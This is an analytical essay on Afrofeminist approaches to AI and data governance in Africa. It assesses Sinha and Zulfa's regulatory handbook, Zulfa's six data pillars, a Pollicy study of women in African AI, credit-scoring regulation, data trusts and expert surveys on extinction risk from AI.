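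In the example, the themes conflict. Stricter moderation would remove more of the abuse that drives women offline, but also more harmless videos. The creators can usefully explain how much each problem harms them, but only the platform knows how often its software makes each kind of mistake. The procedure has no step that involves the platform or requires it to share those figures.

In the handbook, Sinha and Zulfa say participation in design is often not genuine because people have little real choice about taking part, the cost and time shut out critical voices, and designers rarely act on what they hear. All three problems could also undermine Sinha and Zulfa's own procedure. A creator who spends a day with officials loses a day's income, so the government would have to pay her. It would also have to publish what it did and did not change in response to her comments.

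### What women who work in AI told Pollicy

Pollicy's 2022 study of women in the field, which Zulfa did not write, gives some idea of the obstacles they face. The researchers found participants through their own networks and referrals, recorded long interviews, and coded the transcripts by theme. They planned for 28 participants but reached 11, in eight countries from Tunisia to Mauritius, none of them in Southern Africa. They also abandoned two planned focus groups. Pollicy writes that it based the sample size on saturation, the point at which further interviews add little, but this is hard to reconcile with reaching 17 fewer women than planned.

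Most of the eleven had learned their skills partly through workshops, internships and online courses. A Tanzanian academic said people assumed someone else had written her code, and that examiners were harder on her students because their supervisor was a woman. Others described turning down trips because of childcare, or returning from maternity leave to find that their field had changed. A woman in Nigeria said companies appointed female co-founders for publicity. Many of their difficulties, including scarce data, unreliable internet, visa refusals and banks that preferred foreign software, affected men too. They also reported good things, such as grants, doctorates and more free time.

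These interviews help identify obstacles but cannot show how common each one is. Everyone in the sample had stayed in the field, so the study may miss what drives women out. Pollicy cites a 2021 survey of 160 African companies in which women made up 29% of the AI workforce, and a Google report that put them at 15% of all African developers. The World Economic Forum's global figure for AI and data jobs was about 32%. Women are clearly a minority in African AI, but on these figures their share is not much lower than the global one.

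### Would more women change what gets built?

Pollicy concludes that there is a "direct connection" between the shortage of women in AI and algorithms that treat men as the standard. Several participants believed this, but the study did not compare products made by mixed teams with products made by men. The projects the women described also offer little support. The women were predicting crop yields, measuring air quality, finding villages that needed solar power, and translating Ghanaian languages. Breast cancer survival was the only subject that mainly concerned women. A local man might also have chosen these local problems, so the interviews are better evidence for hiring Africans than for hiring women in particular.

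On the IGF panel, Bridget Boakye of the Tony Blair Institute said that women held about 45% of appointments as data protection commissioners in Africa, and that women's leadership was associated with more activity and more laws. The number of African countries with data protection laws had risen from about 28 to 33 in around two years. But countries all over the world were passing these laws at the time, whoever was in charge.

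A developer's influence is also limited. CIPIT argues that bias can enter before anyone designs a model, because women who lack phones or identity documents leave fewer records. A woman who joins the lender's team inherits the same data as her colleagues. She might notice that the model treats savings groups as a risk, but she would still need a manager who cared about the problem.

Sinha and Zulfa take this to its extreme in "Inclusion as a trap", the handbook's story about digital lessons for refugee children. A multinational technology company owns the charity that runs the lessons, and it secretly takes data from the children and their guardians to build a system that detects people's race at borders. The children and their families are included in a system that may later be used to turn them away. Hiring refugee women as teachers or programmers would not have helped unless they could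 see what the owner was doing and stop it. Sinha and Zulfa would shut the programme down, which would also end the lessons. They don't consider giving the school to another operator or making the company delete the data.

The story fits the argument about the limits of reform that Sinha and Zulfa take from bell hooks. They conclude from this argument that short-term fixes to AI should be secondary to changing the structures around it. Yet most of what they ask for, from hiring rules to school lessons, is reform. Strictly putting structural change first would also be hard on a trader who has just been denied credit by an AI model, since she needs the model fixed before anyone reorganises the economy.

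Schelenz (2025), in *Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way out of this difficulty. She writes about American Black feminism, so her conclusions apply to Afrofeminism only where the two make similar arguments. She thinks Black feminism is good at showing how AI affects people differently according to their position in society. But Black feminist critics of AI often work inside the institutions they want to change, which makes it hard for them to escape established ways of thinking. She favours a continuum from small strategic steps to structural critique, rather than ranking reform below transformation. On that view, a seat on a procurement team is worth having even if it doesn't change the industry.

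Schelenz also warns that presenting people's lived experience can essentialise it, as if all members of a group shared one nature. A hiring rule that favours lived experience runs this risk. A graduate from Lagos may know no more than her male colleagues about how a farmer in northern Ghana uses a phone, and she cannot speak for all African women, even if her employer expects her to. The anthropologists who run a CASTAC blog series on African technology similarly observe that its effects differ by class and ability as well as gender. Zulfa does better than the American tradition on language, which is central to her account. Schelenz finds that the American tradition has paid less attention to it.

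The argument from fairness still holds. AI jobs bring money and influence, and women should have an equal chance at them even if they build exactly what men would have built. Shilongo told the IGF panel it was unfortunate that African women so often had to come to such events to talk about being included. A man in the audience worried that by concentrating on the margins, the women might marginalise themselves and leave the big questions to others. For a woman on a procurement team, the big question is usually whether to buy the system at all, and she can help decide that only if her vote counts.

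## How does she want AI and data to be governed?

In the handbook, Sinha and Zulfa give policymakers eleven questions to ask about a proposed AI system and a rough guide to acting on the answers. Zulfa's own 2024 report is more about data than AI systems, and its six principles, which she calls pillars, are much harder to turn into rules.

### The questions and the responses

The questions come under five values:

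- Agency: Do people have to use the system? Can they control it? Is there a wide gap between the people who use it and the people it affects?
- Equality and dignity: Does it model or predict human behaviour? Is it likely to affect women or other groups at risk?
- Safety: Is harm likely, or would it be severe? Can anyone reasonably estimate this with existing knowledge?
- Accountability: How far can humans supervise it? Does a private company design it, run it or both? Can a supervisor check its results independently?
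- Privacy: Does it use personal data, even in anonymised form?

A government also has to choose among three modes of regulation. Legislation is the strongest, because courts can enforce it, but Sinha and Zulfa think it reaches only harms that somebody can identify and prove. Under self-regulation, companies write their own codes, which can cover harms that the law misses, but a company that breaks its code faces only soft sanctions. Under co-regulation, the government sets the goals and supervises, while industry writes the standards. Sinha and Zulfa doubt that the voluntary principles of companies such as Microsoft, Google and IBM are enough when governments use AI on the public.

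How strict the rules should be depends on how likely and how severe the harm is.

| Likelihood and severity | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Likely and severe | Predictive policing, credit rating or dropout prediction that involves the state, with incomplete data and no thorough impact assessment | Ban until the problems are fixed |
| Unlikely but severe | Flood prediction, crop-price forecasts | Human rights assessment, run by the state |
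| Likely but mild | Traffic management, some early pilots | Strong redress, with compensation even for one person |
| Unlikely and mild | Systems with sound data and methods that do not directly affect rights | Light regulation and industry codes |

A further rule overrides the table. If nobody can reasonably estimate how likely or severe the harm would be, the government must not deploy the system until scientific knowledge improves. This very cautious rule is a problem for pilots, because people often discover a system's faults by trying it on a small scale. A sensible regulator would probably allow a pilot in which staff still make every decision and the software's answers are only recorded for comparison.

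Sinha and Zulfa do not always follow their own scheme. They suggest self-regulation for farming tools, but their table lists crop-price forecasts as a case for state assessment. In one of their invented stories, a travel company's chatbot secretly reads customers' emotions and nudges them to buy. They class this as harmful in itself, yet their remedies are honest marketing, human oversight and a clearer privacy notice, so that users can consent. This response is surprisingly mild, given that they think people have stopped reading privacy notices.

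### Credit scoring, step by step

Suppose a lender in Kampala wants to use software that scores borrowers from their phone records. The handbook discusses credit scoring at several points, and a regulator who put its questions in order would go roughly like this:

1. Is it compulsory? No law forces anyone to use it, but if most lenders adopt such scores, borrowers will have nowhere else to go. Sinha and Zulfa therefore want the state to consider regulating it.
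2. Who controls it, and whom does it affect? The lender uses the software and the borrower lives with the result. She cannot change how it works.
3. Does it predict behaviour? Yes, so the lender must explain why it is more accurate than older methods and disclose what data it uses.
4. Is it likely to affect women? Probably, given the simulation in which models approved businesses with signs of a female owner far less often.
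5. How likely and severe is the harm? Sinha and Zulfa think there is a reasonable risk that it is both likely and severe.
6. Can anyone estimate it? Only partly. The lender knows who defaulted, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.
7. What about supervision, private companies and personal data? A private company runs the system on personal data, so data protection law applies, and an employee needs the power to overturn a score.
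8. Can that employee check a score independently? If not, the lender should not rely on it.

The handbook contains two proposals for how regulators should treat credit rating. The table lists it under a ban, but in the text Sinha and Zulfa propose limits on the data lenders may use, compulsory pilots, and a co-regulatory committee to certify how lenders prepare their data. The two proposals are compatible if the ban applies to state systems with incomplete data and no proper assessment, and the conditions apply to private lenders. But a borrower suffers the same harm whoever owns the software, so it would be better to ban any scoring system that fails its pilot.

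At the fourth step, the regulator would assess gender impact by working out how a policy or service will meet the needs of women, men and people of other genders. Sinha and Zulfa take the assessment's four stages from the Equality Institute, which are to define the issue, understand the context, analyse the options and make recommendations. In the lender's case, the regulator might find that many women save through informal groups, then compare a model that ignores those savings with one that counts them. Sinha and Zulfa add that the assessment should consider overlapping inequalities and continue throughout design and use.

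They also propose an equality duty for high-impact sectors such as policing and finance. Public authorities would have to "have due regard to the need to" eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The wording matches British law, and a case there suggests that such a duty can work. In 2020, the English Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its duty by failing to check whether facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. However, the duty binds only public bodies, so in this example it would apply to the regulator, not the lender. It also requires an authority to consider equality but does not guarantee an equal result.

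### Checking a machine by hand

The last step depends on retrospective adequation, Sinha's standard for systems whose workings nobody can follow. In *Navigating Transparency in EU's AI Act*, Sinha says he presented it in January 2019 as "post facto adequation". He borrows from administrative law, which requires public bodies to record reasons for their decisions. A neural network may be too opaque to give such reasons, so he instead requires the system to give a human supervisor enough information about the model and the data to assess the case by ordinary methods. The standard does not require an account of how the system reached its answer.

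A loan officer, for instance, might see the borrower's income, earlier loans and mobile-money balance, and judge from these whether she can repay. If the score depended on what time of day she buys airtime, he would have no way to assess the score and should not use it.

Sinha also states a stricter version, in which AI may influence a high-risk decision only if a person could look at the data and reach the same conclusion. That would exclude some of the most useful systems, such as a model that found tumours no radiologist could see, even if biopsies kept confirming its results. Requiring an independent assessment is easier to defend, because a doctor could order the biopsy. But these assessments cost money, so a lender that makes thousands of tiny loans a day would probably check only appeals and a sample.

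### Weak enforcement and borrowed laws

Zulfa's 2024 study suggests that many regulators are unable to govern AI and data in the way she wants. The four countries it covers, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya and Zambia, all have data protection laws. A Zambian respondent said that after a data breach at a large mobile-money company, everyone in the room felt they were making up the procedure as they went along. Zulfa attributes weak enforcement to lack of money, overlapping mandates, regulators who are not independent and policymakers who know little about data. The laws also focus on information that identifies a person and largely leave out anonymised and aggregated data.

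The study was small and most respondents knew little about its subject, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Enforcement had already proved possible in Kenya, where she found the most progress. In 2023 the country's data protection commissioner fined a digital lender almost three million shillings for misusing people's contact details to chase debts.

Respondents also complained that African countries take their laws from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One Kenyan told Zulfa that governments short of time and resources, or eager for investment, tend to adopt rules unchanged. The complaint cannot be true of all four countries, because Ghana passed its law in 2012 and Côte d'Ivoire in 2013, before the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, although both laws may owe something to earlier European rules. Adopting European rules can also help the people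 Zulfa cares about. Kenya's 2019 law, like the GDPR, limits decisions made solely by machines, a protection that borrowers with unexplained credit scores need.

She objects more strongly to what the laws leave out. None of the four countries had explicit rules on gender-based violence carried out through technology. She thinks online abuse of women gets less attention because policymakers count physical violence more readily. This is why she wants gender data and not just figures split by sex. Loan figures split by sex would show a gap between men and women, while gender data would also record that many women have no land to offer as security. She asks governments to budget for collecting gender data, since they often cut spending on gender equality first.

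### The six pillars

Zulfa proposes that the people who govern data build on six pillars:

- Data justice means taking account of past and present harms and compensating the people who suffered them, because treating everyone alike from now on would leave old wrongs in place.
- Data literacy means teaching citizens and policymakers enough to take part in decisions.
- Situated knowledge means valuing what people know from their own bodies and circumstances.
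- Decoloniality means giving local and indigenous knowledge priority over Western ways of knowing.
- Legal plurality means recognising forms of "community justice" alongside the courts.
- Feminist movement building means funding and listening to feminist organisations, which she admits are falling behind in technical skill.

A regulator could fairly object that the pillars are not tests, since nobody can fine a company for lacking situated knowledge. Zulfa offers them to support thinking, and some African feminists would say that supplying regulators with tests is not their job. But she also wants the pillars to change how governments handle data, so somebody has to translate them into rules. Data justice could become a right to compensation, and data literacy could become a requirement to explain a system in local languages. The handbook's questions are more useful for writing such rules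 than the pillars are, even though the handbook came out first.

Legal plurality is the riskiest of the six. Women often cannot afford lawyers or reach a court, and Zulfa expects community justice to be cheaper, quicker and more familiar. But customary forums have often favoured men, especially over land and inheritance. In 2004, South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down a customary rule of male inheritance. If a man shares intimate pictures of his former wife, elders who value reconciliation may press her to forgive him.

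Zulfa would presumably answer that she wants only systems grounded in intersectionality, which excludes a forum of that kind. Kenya's constitution offers a more practical safeguard by forbidding traditional dispute resolution that violates the Bill of Rights. A woman should also be able to go to court instead. Even a fair village forum would have little power over a foreign platform, so community justice is more promising for disputes between neighbours than for claims against companies.

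### Who would hold the data?

Zulfa's other communal proposal, made with Sinha, is data stewardship. One form they mention is a data trust, in which trustees manage data under a legal duty to the people it comes from. Women in several savings groups might put their repayment records in a trust, which would let lenders use them on agreed terms. A lender that wanted to sell the records would have to ask the trustees, who can bargain better than any one saver. This applies Ubuntu's idea of shared duties to data, and it addresses unequal power better than asking each woman for her individual consent.

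Sinha and Zulfa concede that full communal ownership could waste data by keeping it from people who would use it well. They prefer a partial commons, in which others may use the data but no single company gets all of its value. They don't work out the details, such as who pays the trustees.

The trust also needs safeguards against unfairness within its own community. The Namibian conservation scheme mentioned earlier invoked Ubuntu but benefited only men, and a data trust run by village leaders could do the same. Reserving seats for women would help, though a chairman's wife who held one might not represent a widow's interests. Each member should also be able to withdraw her records or complain to an outside regulator. Sinha's view that the individual should come first in a conflict supports these rights, though they would somewhat weaken collective control.

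### African policy since 2024

African governments had already taken up some of these ideas through the African Union, whose 2022 data policy framework encourages members to consider collective privacy rights and data trusts. Sinha and Zulfa cite the framework, so the AU influenced them on this point. But the AU is not consistent. According to the University of Cape Town's *Artificial Intelligence and Development in Africa* (2024), the scholar Yousif Hassan argued at an August 2024 seminar that the AU's science strategy treats data as a private resource for commercial use, while civil society groups treat it as communal.

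By mid-2025, 38 of the AU's 55 members had data protection laws and 14 had national AI strategies, according to *African Data Ethics* (Barrett, Okolo and colleagues, 2025). Kenya published its strategy in March 2025, and a summit in Kigali the next month proposed a $60 billion African AI fund. A regulator cannot use a strategy to ban a credit score, because a strategy is not a law. Kenya's data protection law is closer to the handbook's recommendations, because it requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing.

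Barrett and colleagues also drew six principles from 50 documents on African philosophy and data ethics. Several resemble Zulfa's pillars, including challenging unequal power and putting marginalised communities at the centre. The principles also include investment in local data institutions and infrastructure, which her pillars do not. This is the closest to what governments proposed in Kigali. Many African writers were making similar arguments, so the resemblance is not evidence that anyone borrowed from Zulfa.

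Uganda's policy on digital ID in 2026 conflicts with her proposals, and the ID still leaves out millions of people. Sinha and Zulfa would require less proof of identity for lower-risk services, some of which might need only a person's age range. A clinic could then treat a woman without an ID card, but the old man whose card understated his age would still have to prove his age to get his grant.

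### Human extinction and the rule on unknown harm

The handbook opens by criticizing "fear-mongering". Sinha and Zulfa cite a newspaper essay about a survey of over 700 researchers, half of whom reportedly saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar. They say such fears, like AI hype, ascribe superhuman abilities to what are "essentially statistical models" and distract people from the harm AI already does.

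The survey appears to be AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which had 738 responses. Of the respondents, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction. The median estimate was 5%, and a quarter put the chance at zero. The essay's wording is closer to a question about humans losing control of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 10% for that question, but from only 162 answers. The claim about half of 700 researchers was therefore loose, though researchers had expressed the concern.

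Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The medians were again 5% and 10%, though the share who gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell to 38%. Only 15% of those invited took part. Grace points out in *FAQ* that respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so activists probably did not produce the result. The answers are still guesses, and they can change greatly with the wording of the question.

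The same researchers were poor at predicting progress. In 2023 they thought AI would need about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). AI systems now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They may still be statistical models, but that description is no longer much of a guide to what they can do. The argument about extinction doesn't depend on machines being sentient either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom AI Impacts quoted in the survey, wrote that the concern was "not spooky emergent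 consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

Sinha and Zulfa have a better case about attention. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the same worry among critics, who think speculation about the future draws research and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. A ministry with three people working on AI does have to choose which risks to work on, but people can be concerned about both kinds. In the 2023 survey, 71% of researchers thought that AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. Even with practical safeguards, the experts gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030, including inequality and unemployment as well as weapons and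 cyberattacks. Catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

The handbook's rule also connects the two concerns. If experts put the chance of extinction anywhere from zero to over 25%, and their answers depend on how they are asked, it is hard to say that anyone can reasonably estimate it. Read literally, the rule would then forbid governments to deploy the most capable models. Sinha and Zulfa could reply that they meant particular uses, and that a clinic can estimate the harm from an assistant that checks diagnoses. That reading is reasonable, and without it the rule would have stopped the Nairobi trial that found fewer medical errors. But it leaves out harms that come from a model's general abilities, such as helping someone attack a power grid. The handbook's principle that severe harm deserves scrutiny even when it is unlikely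 would support a state-run assessment of those harms.

Few African governments could assess such a model alone, and Sinha and Zulfa acknowledge that most governments lack the skills even for ordinary impact assessments. Several governments could share the work through the African Union, or refuse to buy a model unless they can see independent test results. They could then keep a dangerous model out of their own ministries, but they could not stop anyone from building it without the cooperation of the countries where companies train these models.
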